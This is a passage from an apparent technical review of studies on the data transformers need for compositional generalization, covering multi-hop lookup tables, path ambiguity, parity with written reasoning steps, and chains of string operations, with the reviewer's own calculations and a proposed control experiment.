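| 3-hop | Direct | 2.58 | 6.0 |
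| 2-hop | Written steps | 2.09 | 4.3 |
| 3-hop | Written steps | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| 5-hop | Written steps | 1.80 | 3.5 |

Written steps help most on the 3-hop task. With them, going from 50 to 200 symbols multiplies the required data by about 11, compared with the factor of 36 implied by the exponent without them. The 36 is partly extrapolated, because the researchers left out the largest 3-hop runs as too demanding. With written steps, adding hops also barely increases the data required, since the exponent for five hops is about the same as for three.

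The theorem covers only the 2-hop task, but the same rough count can be applied to the other two. In both, the context of the fragment (x1, x2) consists of two further inputs, so there are n² contexts and n⁴ possible inputs. The exponent is then 3 − 0.5/k, which is 2.5 for k = 1 and 2.75 for k = 2. The measured exponents, 2.43 and 2.58, are near 2.5. This is a plausibility check, not a proof, but it shows why a longer input makes evidence scarcer. There are more possible contexts, so two fragments are less likely to occur in the same one.

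For the 2-hop task, the exponent is 2.26 without written steps and 2.09 with them. The theory doesn't allow a much larger drop, and the difference of 0.17 is small compared with the variation in the measurements. With written steps, the 3-hop exponent is 0.33 lower than the 2-hop exponent, for no obvious reason. Written steps could still save data without changing the exponent, which describes only how fast the data requirement grows. For example, if they halved the required data at every size, the exponent would stay the same.

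The measured 2-hop exponent of 2.26 falls within the theory's range of 2 to 2.5, but the data can't determine k, the number of shared contexts the model needs. The theorem gives an exponent of 2.25 for k = 2, close to the measured value. For k = 1, however, its full formula includes a factor of log n, which alone would raise the apparent exponent from 2 to about 2.2 over the range from 50 to 200 symbols.

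### Exponents below 2

The values of 1.76 and 1.80 cannot hold indefinitely as n grows. The table f1 has n² random entries, 70% of them in use, and each example shows only one entry. A model that has seen only a small share of the entries has to guess the rest, so the required data must eventually grow at least as fast as n².

The exponent can still come out below 2 over a range of only 50 to 200 symbols, and measurement error may explain much of the difference. Each threshold is known only to within a factor of 4/3. Errors in opposite directions at the two ends of the range would shift the exponent by about 0.2, almost enough to turn 1.80 into 2.

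Needing a fixed number of examples regardless of the number of symbols, n, would also lower the fitted slope. Suppose, for illustration, that a task needs 3n² + 3,000 examples. The fixed 3,000 make up 29% of the total at 50 symbols but only 2% at 200. A straight line fitted to such data on logarithmic scales has a slope of about 1.8, even though the requirement grows as n² for large n.

The training procedure could produce such an effect. Chang and colleagues updated the weights after every 16,384 examples, or after the whole training set if it was smaller. An epoch is therefore one update for 10,000 examples but about ten for 160,000. With a limit of 100 epochs, small training sets get far fewer updates, so a model may need extra data to succeed within the limit. This would affect training with written steps most, because it requires the smallest training sets. More runs with larger numbers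 of symbols could show whether the line becomes steeper.

### Model size and architecture

Chang and colleagues repeated the direct-training measurements with three sizes of GPT-2, ranging from 4 to 48 layers, to find out whether a larger model would need less data.

| Parameters | 2-hop | Parallel 2-hop | 3-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
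| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The paper describes the exponents as invariant, which is fair for the 2-hop and 3-hop tasks, where the largest model did no better than the smallest. In the parallel task, the exponent fell by 0.30, a larger drop than written steps produced in the 2-hop task. The middle row is slightly below the main results for the parallel and 3-hop tasks (2.43 and 2.58), which gives an idea of how much these estimates vary.

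Changes to the procedure had similar effects on the 2-hop exponent. Halving the learning rate gave 2.21, and reducing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to a tenth of its original value gave 2.20. A looser criterion, 95% accuracy within 10 epochs, gave 2.06.

The researchers also tried Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence by updating a running state instead of using transformers' attention mechanism. Its 2-hop exponent was 2.00, at the lower end of the theory's range. Training became unstable with more than 100 symbols, so this figure comes from only a twofold range of sizes. The result makes it less likely that the steep growth is specific to transformers, but it is weak evidence about the exact exponent.

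### More hops without written steps

Chang and colleagues mostly varied the number of symbols. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the facts fixed and varied the number of hops. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. The training data contained all the facts but only some of the multi-hop questions, always with direct answers. They tested the model on other questions with the same number of hops.

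A smaller dataset had 250 people and 10 relations, and a larger one had 500 people and 20 relations. The researchers chose a number of 2-hop training questions that worked well, then multiplied it until the model exceeded 80% accuracy on longer questions:

| Hops | Questions needed, 10 relations | Share of all possible questions | Questions needed, 20 relations | Share of all possible questions |
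|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

These figures are approximate because the researchers tested only certain multiples and did not look for the smallest sufficient number of 2-hop questions. But the transition was abrupt. With 20 relations, the model's accuracy on 4-hop questions rose from 6.3% after training on a million of them to 100% after two million.

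The number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, but more slowly than the number of possible questions. With 20 relations, each additional hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20 and the number needed by about 10. The model therefore generalizes from an eighth of the possible 4-hop questions to the rest.

Yao, Du and colleagues then asked whether the extra data was needed to chain more facts or to cover the larger number of ways to combine relations. They created 4-hop questions in which the first two relations were always the same. The model still had to chain four facts, but it needed only the original 20,000 questions. That number rose quickly when they allowed more relations in those positions, so most of the extra data is needed to cover the combinations.

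This agrees in direction with the results of Chang and colleagues, though the sizes are not comparable. In the lookup-table tasks, direct training never shows single entries. In the experiments of Yao, Du and colleagues, the model saw every fact on its own but still needed many examples of chaining them. Neither pretraining nor a larger model removed this need. A pretrained GPT-2 needed the same multiples on the larger dataset, as did models with up to 770 million parameters on the smaller one.

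Direct answers to longer questions also require more layers. The model found the bridge entities in order, from lower layers to higher ones. On the smaller dataset, a 3-layer model scored 96% on 2-hop questions, 55% on 3-hop and 38% on 4-hop, while a 5-layer model scored at least 95% on all three. A model that writes its steps can avoid this limit by reusing the same layers for each step.

Without written steps, the model needed less data when it learned shorter questions first. Training on 2-hop, then 3-hop and finally 4-hop questions reduced the number of 4-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. The shorter questions added 132,000, so the total was still almost nine times smaller. Their answers are also intermediate values of longer questions, so the model practised the first part of a chain before it had to complete one. The researchers removed test questions that contained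 one of the shorter training questions, so the model could not recall a memorized answer for the first part. Mixing the same shorter questions into the training data from the start brought only modest gains.

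## The same test with one variable used twice

All the lookup-table tasks in the previous section are trees. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on the non-tree task, t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3), in which x2 feeds both tables. They again marked 70% of each table's entries as seen. With 50 symbols, they trained the same 96-million-parameter model on sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The model did worse than on the 2-hop task, both with and without written steps.

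The change gives x2 a second route to the answer but also makes the second table 50 times larger, so the cause is harder to establish.

### Which pairs are interchangeable

Suppose the first table gives the intermediate value 7 for the pairs (1, 4), (2, 4) and (5, 3). If x3 is 6, the answer comes from these entries of the second table:

| x1, x2 | b | Entry used in the 2-hop task | Entry used in the non-tree task |
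|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 7 | f2(7, 6) | f2(7, 4, 6) |
| 2, 4 | 7 | f2(7, 6) | f2(7, 4, 6) |
| 5, 3 | 7 | f2(7, 6) | f2(7, 3, 6) |

In the 2-hop task, all three pairs lead to the same entry for every x3, so a model can swap any one for any other. In the non-tree task, the first two pairs still lead to the same entry because they have the same x2. The third leads to a different entry, and since the table is random, its answer matches theirs only about one time in 50. So in this task, two pairs (x1, x2) and (x1', x2') with the same b are guaranteed to be interchangeable only if x2 = x2'.

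This leaves each pair with far fewer counterparts. In the 2-hop task, about 35 other usable pairs have the same b. In the non-tree task, a counterpart must also have the same x2. About 34 other usable pairs have the same x2, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same b, so a pair has about 0.7 counterparts on average.

False matches also become harder to rule out. With one shared context per comparison, they are about as common as genuine matches in the 2-hop task. The non-tree task has about as many false matches but only 0.7 genuine ones, so it needs about one more shared context per comparison to reach the same ratio. A learner that knew x2 had to match would have fewer pairs to compare, but it would first have to discover this from the data.

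Chang and colleagues ran their coverage algorithm on both tasks and found, as expected, that for training sets of the same size, the k-coverage contained a smaller share of the test items in the non-tree task. They predicted that a model would form a separate internal state for each combination of b and x2, rather than one state for each b.

### Direct training

Chang and colleagues plot the accuracies for these experiments and give an exact figure for only one non-tree run, but the overall pattern is clear. Accuracy on the 2-hop task jumped to complete success at about 20,000 examples, while accuracy on the non-tree task did not jump, and the model still did not generalize fully with 50,000 examples.

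As before, the researchers measured accuracy 100 epochs after the model reached 99% on its training data. By then the model had learned its training examples, but it could not reliably answer new combinations of the same entries.

A model about 16 times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, was not noticeably more accurate at any training set size. A small four-layer Mamba model showed a similar trend, which makes it less likely that the failure comes from the attention mechanism of transformers.

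Much longer training did help. A model trained for 36,000 epochs on 50,000 examples reached 96% accuracy. At three or four weight updates per epoch, this run had more than 100,000 updates, whereas the standard test came only 300 to 400 updates after the model had fitted its training data. The run suggests that with a large training set, path ambiguity mostly slows learning, although Chang and colleagues call it a "structural barrier". Similarly, on the 2-hop task with 10,000 examples, accuracy on items with little evidence improved only after very long training.

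### "Nearly exhaustive" combinations

Chang and colleagues describe 50,000 examples as a nearly exhaustive set. The number of combinations that use only seen entries is about

0.7 × 0.7 × 50³ = 61,250

so 50,000 examples are 82% of these permitted combinations and 40% of all 125,000 possible inputs. About 11,250 permitted combinations remain outside the training set. By comparison, a third of the permitted combinations was enough in the 2-hop task.

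Chang and colleagues also use the phrase in their main claim about written steps, which they have since softened. In the 2025 version, they wrote that models trained with written steps "still cannot resolve path ambiguities" without seeing nearly all possible in-domain combinations. In the ICLR version, they write that written steps do not "completely" resolve the problem without such data, but do reduce the data required to some extent.

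### The clustering measure

To find out which internal states the models had formed, Chang and colleagues again compared the average cosine similarity of internal vectors within and between groups of inputs. They call the difference the intra–inter cosine gap. A gap near zero means the grouping doesn't match any clusters in the model's states.

The result depends on how the researchers sort the inputs. Grouping by b gave gaps of up to 0.50 in the 2-hop task. For the non-tree model that reached 96%, they tried two groupings:

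| Inputs in the same group have | Largest gap at any layer and position |
|---|---|
| The same b | 0.01 |
| The same b and the same x2 | 0.18 |

The first figure shows that the model did not form a common state for each value of b, although it answered almost all test items correctly. The second figure fits the prediction that its states would depend on both b and x2.

However, the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because inputs with the same b and x2 share an input symbol, while most inputs from different groups do not. A transformer's vector at the position of x2 starts out as a representation of that symbol, so some of the similarity within groups may have nothing to do with b. A stricter test would be whether, among inputs with the same x2, those with the same b are more similar than those with different b. Grouping by b alone has less of this problem, so the gap of 0.01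 is more informative.

A second experiment supports the view that the model combined its inputs differently. The researchers ran the model on one input, replaced a single internal state with the corresponding state from an altered input with a different b, and measured how far the output moved towards the altered input's answer. An effect of 1 means that the replacement changed the output as much as altering the input itself would have, and 0 means it made no difference. The table compares the non-tree model with a 2-hop model, using test items with strong evidence for the latter:

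| Layer | 2-hop, at x1 | 2-hop, at x2 | 2-hop, at x3 | Non-tree, at x1 | Non-tree, at x2 | Non-tree, at x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.96 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.98 |

In the 2-hop model, the state at x1 no longer matters after the first layer. The state at x2 already holds the information the model needs about both inputs, and by the third layer this information has moved to x3, where the model produces its answer. In the non-tree model, the states at x1 and x2 both matter through the second layer, and the state at x1 still matters in the third. The model combines information from the two inputs only at x3. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on direct access to both input symbols rather than on an intermediate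 result.

This is a reasonable way to do the task. The calculation below shows that about half of the permitted combinations each use an entry in the second table that no other combination uses. For those combinations, working out b first gives the model no advantage over memorizing the answer for x1, x2 and x3 together.

### Training with written steps

With written steps, the target is b followed by t, as in the 2-hop task. Chang and colleagues again plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them. The non-tree model was more accurate with written steps than without them, but it did not reach perfect accuracy under training conditions where the 2-hop model did.

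The researchers also measured clustering at the position of the written b, using models trained on 10,000 examples. In the 2-hop task, the vectors clustered by b, and adding x2 to the grouping made little difference. In the non-tree task, adding x2 increased the gap considerably in all eight layers. The 2-hop model serves as a control because, if sharing x2 were enough to make the vectors similar at this position, the gap would have grown in both tasks.

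Chang and colleagues interpret this as the absence of a "disentangled" state, meaning a representation of b that doesn't vary with x2. But the model predicts t from its state at the position of b, and in the non-tree task t depends on x2, so even a perfect model would have to bring x2 into that state before producing the answer. It could do this in the upper layers alone, so an increase in every layer gives some information about when the model brings x2 in, but doesn't show that the model has made a mistake.

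Dependence on x1 would be a mistake, because x1 has no further effect on the answer once b is known. The two groupings don't measure this dependence, since inputs with the same b and x2 count as one group whatever their x1. Researchers could test for it directly by changing x1 in the text, keeping b, x2 and x3 fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. The model that Yao and colleagues trained on invented facts passed a test of this kind.

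Chang and colleagues hypothesize that the remaining errors occur because written steps do not provide enough evidence that different pairs (x1, x2) with the same b should give the same result in the second step. The evidence is limited because this is true only when x2 is also the same. They did not test the hypothesis separately, though they suggest that path ambiguity may also contribute to failures in planning.

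The hypothesis is plausible, but it covers two problems. First, the model must learn to use b and x2 together, which follows from the second route. Second, the training data contain few examples in which different values of x1 lead to the same entry. This would also be true with a large second table and no shared variable.

### How much the larger table explains

The following figures are the average number of examples that bear on each entry when there are 50 symbols. They are calculated from the published set-up, not reported by Chang and colleagues, and are based on the assumption that the researchers filled the three-argument table at random and marked 70% of it as seen, as they did with the smaller tables.

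| | 2-hop | Non-tree |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the second table | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Permitted combinations | 61,250 | 61,250 |
| Second-table entries these combinations use | 1,750 | about 44,300 |
| Other combinations that use the same entry | about 35 | about 0.7 |
| Combinations that share their entry with no other | almost none | about half |

The non-tree task uses only about half of the 87,500 entries marked as seen. For a given x2, the roughly 35 usable values of x1 lead to only about 25 different values of b, so the other entries for that x2 never come up.

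The probability that a combination shares its entry with no other combination is about 0.5. Each of the 49 other values of x1 has a 0.7 × 1/50 = 0.014 chance of being usable and giving the same b, so the chance that none does is 0.986⁴⁹.

Because the table is random, any learner has to see all 44,300 entries to answer every permitted combination. Even with perfectly chosen examples, it would need 72% of the permitted combinations, compared with 3% in the 2-hop task. Random examples repeat some entries, so a random set of 50,000 covers only about 38,000 of the 44,300.

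Written steps cannot lower this limit, because they reveal entries of the second table no faster than final answers do. Adding more symbols would not reduce the required share of combinations either, because in the non-tree task the number of entries in use and the number of permitted combinations both grow as n³. In the 2-hop task, the entries grow only as n², so the share of combinations a learner must see shrinks as n grows.

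Much of the need for nearly exhaustive data therefore comes from the task, because even a perfect learner would need as much to answer every permitted combination.

### Which combinations the test contains

The in-domain test may not include every permitted combination, however, which affects how to interpret a low score. A "seen" entry could be one of the 70% that the researchers marked as seen, or one that actually occurs in the training sample. The difference hardly matters in the 2-hop task, because with 10,000 examples, fewer than 1% of the remaining combinations use an entry that is missing from the sample.

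In the non-tree task with 50,000 training examples, about 57% of the remaining 11,250 combinations use a second-table entry that is absent from the training data. If the test set were a random sample of those 11,250 combinations, no learner could be expected to score much above 44%, even with lucky guesses.

The paper defines the in-domain test as combinations whose individual steps the model observed in training, which suggests the stricter meaning. The documentation for the code that Chang and colleagues released lists one setting for the fraction of each table "marked as seen" and another for the number of test items of each coverage type, but it doesn't explain whether the program checks each test item against the training sample.

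The 96% accuracy in the long run makes the stricter meaning much more likely. Since a model can only guess missing entries, it could not have scored 96% if more than about 4% of the test items had needed one. There would also have been enough suitable items, since about 4,800 of the 11,250 remaining combinations use entries that occur in the training data and the test needs only 2,000.

### Failures on entries the model has seen

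If the test follows the stricter definition, the missing entries cannot explain the errors. With written steps, each test item requires a value of f2(b, x2, x3) that already appeared in training with a different x1, so a learner that ignored x1 could look it up. The first step is an unlikely source of error. Its table is the same kind used in the 2-hop task, where the model succeeds, and each entry appears about six times in the 10,000 examples. The model most likely learned to produce t from the whole input, including x1.

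The data contain the answer, so the failure is the learner's, but the data do little to train the model to ignore x1. The 10,000 examples contain about 9,500 different second-table entries, and only about 500 of these appear with more than one value of x1. For the rest, a model that uses x1 fits the training data just as well as one that ignores it. In the same number of 2-hop examples, each entry appears with nearly six different pairs (x1, x2). A model with too little capacity to memorize each pair would have to find the common pattern, and even a large model gets repeated evidence of it.

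With 50,000 examples, about a quarter of the entries shown in the non-tree task appear with more than one x1. A learner could use these cases to infer that x1 never matters once b is known, and then apply that rule to the other entries. Chang and colleagues call this kind of inference input irrelevance and classify it as a different mechanism from pattern matching.

A similar count helps explain the results of direct training. In the non-tree task, a pair (x1, x2) that has a counterpart shares about 23 contexts with it in a set of 50,000 examples. This is far more than a learner needs to rule out coincidence, so the data determine the answer. But most such pairs have only one counterpart, or occasionally two, so the shared contexts over all counterparts add up to only about 32 agreements per pair. In the 2-hop task, a pair has about 35 counterparts and shares about 0.9 contexts with each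 in a set of 10,000 examples, which gives about 33 agreements.

By this measure, the largest non-tree training set contains about as much evidence per pair as a 2-hop set of 10,000. The 2-hop model also fails the standard test at that size and improves with very long training. Nobody has shown that the total number of agreements determines how fast a model learns, but the match suggests scarce evidence could explain much of the failure in direct training.

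### A control that separates reuse from table size

The 2-hop and non-tree tasks differ in too many ways to show how much harm the second route does by itself. A better comparison would give the second step a large table without using any variable twice:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3, x4)

This task is a tree. Its second table has three arguments and 125,000 entries, as in the non-tree task, but the third argument is a new input instead of x2. The following figures come from the same kind of calculation as before:

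| | Non-tree | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| Second step | f2(b, x2, x3) | f2(b, x3, x4) |
| Variable used twice | x2 | None |
| Entries in the second table | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Permitted combinations | 61,250 | about 3.1 million |
| Different entries in 50,000 examples | about 38,000 | about 38,000 |
| Share of these that occur more than once | 26% | 26% |

The control has 50 times as many permitted combinations, but with training sets of the same size, the model would see about as many different entries about as often in both conditions. With written steps, looking up the entry in the second step would therefore be equally hard in both. The test should again contain only items whose entries occur in the training sample.

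If models did about as badly on the control as on the non-tree task, the size of the table would be enough to explain the remaining errors. If they did much better on the control, using x2 twice would be a separate source of errors. The control should be slightly harder, because it has one more input and the model has to ignore both x1 and x2 after writing b, instead of only x1. Better results on it would therefore be particularly strong evidence that reuse causes a problem.

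The comparison would be less useful for direct training. In a set of 50,000 examples, two pairs with the same b would share only about 0.5 contexts in the control, compared with about 23 in the non-tree task. Each pair would have many more counterparts in the control, but the total number of agreements would be about 16, half as many as in the non-tree task. A low score in the control could then be due to weaker evidence, so we could infer little from it about reuse.

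Nobody appears to have published this experiment. None of Chang and colleagues' four tasks includes a tree with a three-argument table. The comparison in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, mentioned earlier, does not isolate reuse either. The closest recent study, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, discusses functional equivalence but tests new combinations of functions, whereas Chang and colleagues keep the functions fixed and test new combinations of inputs.

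## How many combinations must be seen in parity tasks and string programs

The lookup-table experiments kept the computation fixed and tested models on new inputs. Other researchers vary the computation by defining a few operations, training a model on some ways of chaining them and testing it on the rest. This lets them control how many combinations the model trains on.

### Parity in two-input steps

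A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones among k chosen bits is odd. The model has to learn from examples which k bits were chosen.

Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0 0 and the chosen positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6. They hold three ones, so the answer is 1. A chain of thought can reach it by keeping a running result:

| Position read | Running result before | Bit at this position | Running result after |
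|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every step after the first combines two bits with XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. XOR has four entries to learn, compared with 2,500 in a lookup table for pairs of 50 symbols, so the hard part is finding the chosen positions.

Final answers alone give a learner little help in finding the chosen bits. In random data, a chosen bit matches the answer half the time, just as an irrelevant bit does, and so does the parity of any smaller group of chosen bits. No pattern appears until the learner has the whole set right, and there are 27,405 ways to choose 4 positions out of 30. If the learner also sees the running parity after each chosen bit, it can find one position at a time. Whenever the running parity is 0, the next one equals the next chosen bit, while any other bit matches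 it only half the time. Testing 30 candidates at each of four steps takes 120 checks.

In parity, each chosen bit enters the calculation once and each running result feeds only the next step, so the computation graph is a tree. Results on parity therefore show how much written steps help when there is no path ambiguity.

### What the parity proofs assume

A learner that can store its examples and solve equations doesn't need written steps to learn parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, solves parity with a number of examples proportional to the number of input bits. A proof that direct training is hard must therefore restrict the learner. Two ICLR 2025 papers restrict it in different ways.

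*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified one-layer transformer that is large enough to represent the parity of k chosen bits out of n input bits, but too small to store many examples. If it trains on final answers with a fixed number of passes over the data, the number of examples it needs to do better than guessing grows exponentially with k. If it trains on running results, it reaches perfect accuracy with about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. After training on running results, its attention at each step falls almost entirely on the next chosen bit.

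The proof for written steps requires k, the number of chosen bits, to be roughly between n/(log n)⁵ and n/(log n)⁴. For 100 bits, k would have to be less than one, so the theorem applies to very long inputs. Experiments with 100 bits still show a similar pattern. With final answers only, a small transformer could not learn the task within the budget of 10 million examples once k reached 4. With running results, it succeeded at every k tested from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

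The number of passes over the data also matters. Wen and colleagues trained models on final answers for a parity task that depended on 6 of 20 bits, using 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. Nearly all the models answered new inputs perfectly after 1,000 epochs, whereas training with the running results written out took 5. In this case the written steps mainly saved computation. More data didn't make up for less repetition, since a four-layer model learned the task from 50,000 examples but failed to learn it from a million.

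Kim and Suzuki instead restrict what the learner can observe. It adjusts its weights using only the gradient averaged over all examples, which contains small worst-case errors. Because different parity functions are uncorrelated, the gradient for final answers hardly depends on which positions count, and the errors can hide the small differences that remain. If k is a fixed share of n and the number of examples is exponential in n, direct training needs exponentially many updates. With a polynomial number of examples, the bound is much weaker and shows only that the number of updates must grow with n.

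Their written steps form a balanced tree. In the example above, positions 1 and 3 give 0, positions 4 and 6 give 1, and those two results give the answer, 1. With teacher forcing and slightly more than n² examples, the model can learn any set of positions in a single update. This is partly because its feed-forward layer is fixed in advance to compute XOR, by converting the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to determine which bits the model attends to.

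Teacher forcing also mattered in an experiment with 64 bits, 32 of them chosen. A model trained only on final answers did no better than a constant guess. Another model had a target for every step but used its own earlier outputs during training, and it did no better because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, the model solved the task. It could also learn from its own outputs if a filter blanked out later steps until the earlier ones worked.

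Both proofs concern a hidden subset of the bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) covers the case where every bit counts, and also derives a much better learning bound with written steps than without them.

The benefit of chain-of-thought supervision may come from the extra training targets, from having the steps in the text, or from both. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests these separately. Models trained on chains scored 100% on parity at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but about 50% when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained only on final answers scored 66% at 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs. But models that received the running results as training targets, without writing a chain, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn parity if it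 is trained in log₂ k stages with intermediate supervision. For parity, then, a model can sometimes learn from the steps and later answer without writing them.

The steps should also be consistent. XOR gives the same answer in any order, so one set of positions allows many correct chains. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such variety can make learning harder. It studies chains in which each step is a simple weighted vote over recent bits. A learner can master these chains efficiently from a single consistent source. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the same problem can become intractable when the correct chains come from two sources with different intermediate steps, even if each chain is labeled with its source.

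### From 122 training tasks to thousands

The experiments so far train a model on one set of positions and test it on new inputs. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each set of positions as a separate task. At test time, the prompt contains solved examples for a set that never occurred in training. The model has to infer the positions from these examples and apply those positions to a new input.

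If each of T steps has D options, there are D^T possible tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that a learner can handle all of them after training on

D × ln(100 × D × T)

randomly chosen tasks, with a failure probability of at most 2%. A short count gives the same expression. A random task uses a given option at a given step with probability 1/D, so N tasks all miss it with probability of about e^(−N/D). There are D × T such options, and the expected number of missing ones falls to 0.01 when N reaches the value above. The learner has to see every option at every step, but it doesn't have to see many of their combinations.

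The proof allows unlimited examples of each training task, requires wrong options to be distinguishable from right ones, and uses a statistical procedure in place of a transformer. Experiments suggest that transformers can do about as well. With 15 bits and k chosen positions, training on 122 tasks gave over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks for every k from 3 to 7. Those 122 tasks cover 27% of the 455 possible sets of positions at k = 3, but only 2% of the 6,435 at k = 7. In a smaller test with 10 bits and 2 chosen positions, models without written steps stayed only slightly above chance however many tasks they trained on.

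The result extends to other operations. In one test, the tasks were sequences of additions and multiplications, and a few hundred of them were enough for a model to generalize to more than 33 million. In another, where the model translated a word through a series of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the series, faster than the theorem predicts. The researchers suggest that errors build up along the chain, which their theory doesn't account for.

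Two further experiments, with 10 bits and 3 chosen positions, show why the choice of tasks matters more than their number. In the first, the researchers removed every task containing both position 4 and position 6 from training. The model still scored 96.2% on these tasks, because it had seen each position in other tasks. In the second, they removed every task with position 5 in second place. This leaves 100 of the 120 tasks if the positions are in ascending order, as in the paper's examples. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, no better than chance. The model could see position 5 in first and third place, but it didn't learn from that how to use the position in second place.

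### Chains of bijections

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar contrast in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, using operations closer to lookup tables. Each operation is a bijection, a one-to-one table that replaces every symbol with another. Each task applies a chain of five operations to a string of six symbols. Each place in the chain holds either one of four bijections specific to that place or an "identity" operation that leaves the string unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

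Models trained with written steps reached nearly perfect accuracy on all 3,125 chains after training on 30 to 100 of them. Direct training failed even with 2,000 chains. Training on one operation at a time, with identity in the other four positions, also didn't teach the models to combine operations.

Direct training did work when each task consisted of one bijection and one permutation. After training on 250 of the 625 combinations, the model could handle all 625. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is easier because a bijection changes the symbols themselves, while a permutation changes only their positions.

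They attribute the failure with bijections to the order of a transformer's layers, which also makes questions that combine two facts difficult. To apply F and then G without writing out the intermediate result, the model needs F in an earlier layer than G. To apply them in the opposite order, it needs another copy of each.

Even with written steps, a model still depended on where the operations had appeared in training. About 4 million chains are possible if any of the 21 operations can go in any place. Models trained only on the usual order did not generalize to these chains. Adding 100 chains with operations in unusual places to the training data had limited success, and it helped less as more operations moved from their usual places.

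### Programs that compute the same function

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi and colleagues ask why direct training works on some combinations and fails on others. They compare two sets of six operations on strings of letters. One set consists of random bijections of the alphabet. The other consists of ordinary string functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
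| Shift | Replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet |
| Sort | Puts the letters in alphabetical order |
| Mode | Returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if there is a tie |
| Filter | Keeps only the vowels |
| Concatenate | Joins two strings |
| Union | Joins two strings and drops repeated letters |

A program applies between two and six of these operations, each at most once. Six operations have 720 possible orders. The researchers trained small three-layer transformers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the other 20%. Direct models learned to output only the final string, while step-by-step models also wrote the string after each operation.

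On the random bijections, direct models scored 0% on new programs at every length, even though they had learned the training programs and could apply them to new strings. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. On the string functions, step-by-step models again did very well, but direct models also had considerable success, especially on programs of four to six operations.

Pruthi and colleagues attribute this success to composition equivalence, which means that different programs compute the same function. For example, filtering "dcfoji" to keep only the vowels gives "oi", and sorting that gives "io". Sorting first gives "cdfijo", which also filters to "io". Both orders always give the same result, so a model that has learned one can answer for the other without combining anything new. Order does matter for shift and filter. Filtering "dcfoji" and then shifting gives "pj", but shifting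 first gives "edgpkj", which filters to "e".

Random bijections almost never produce such coincidences. To measure the effect in the string functions, the researchers changed the share of test programs that had an equivalent in the training data:

| Test programs with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
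| 100% | 78.2% |

The researchers defined "equivalent" loosely. They linked two programs if they gave the same output on at least 1% of 1,000 test strings, then put all programs connected by such links in one class. The 720 programs formed only 14 classes. With a threshold of 95%, direct models scored 84% on programs counted as having no equivalent in training, because many of them closely resembled a training program. Partial resemblance can therefore be enough for a direct model to answer correctly.

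Removing a whole class of equivalent programs could also lower the model's accuracy for a reason other than their equivalence. In one class, for instance, most programs end with union followed by concatenate, so without that class the model gets much less practice with this ending.

The bijections allow a cleaner test. Adding the identity operation to a program of six bijections gives 5,040 possible orders. Moving the identity doesn't change the output, so these orders form 720 groups of seven exactly equivalent programs. Direct accuracy again rose with the share of test programs whose group also appeared in training, but the models typically needed four or five members of a group in training before they could answer the others correctly.

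This also casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence. Ramesh and colleagues' direct models scored low, but above zero, on chains of bijections. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that even this limited success came from including training chains in the score and from equivalences created by the identity operation.

A larger model showed the same tendency on real code. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the test problems, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this. But the solutions differ in many ways, so the experiment can't rule out other causes.

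Equivalences can also mislead step-by-step models. On the string functions, these models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate string and still gave the right final answer. On the bijections without identity, which have no equivalences, they were as accurate on the steps as on the final answers.

### Where each operation appears

Written steps don't protect a model from gaps in module coverage, which describes how evenly each operation appears across positions and next to other operations. Pruthi and colleagues measure the difference in positions between training and test data as

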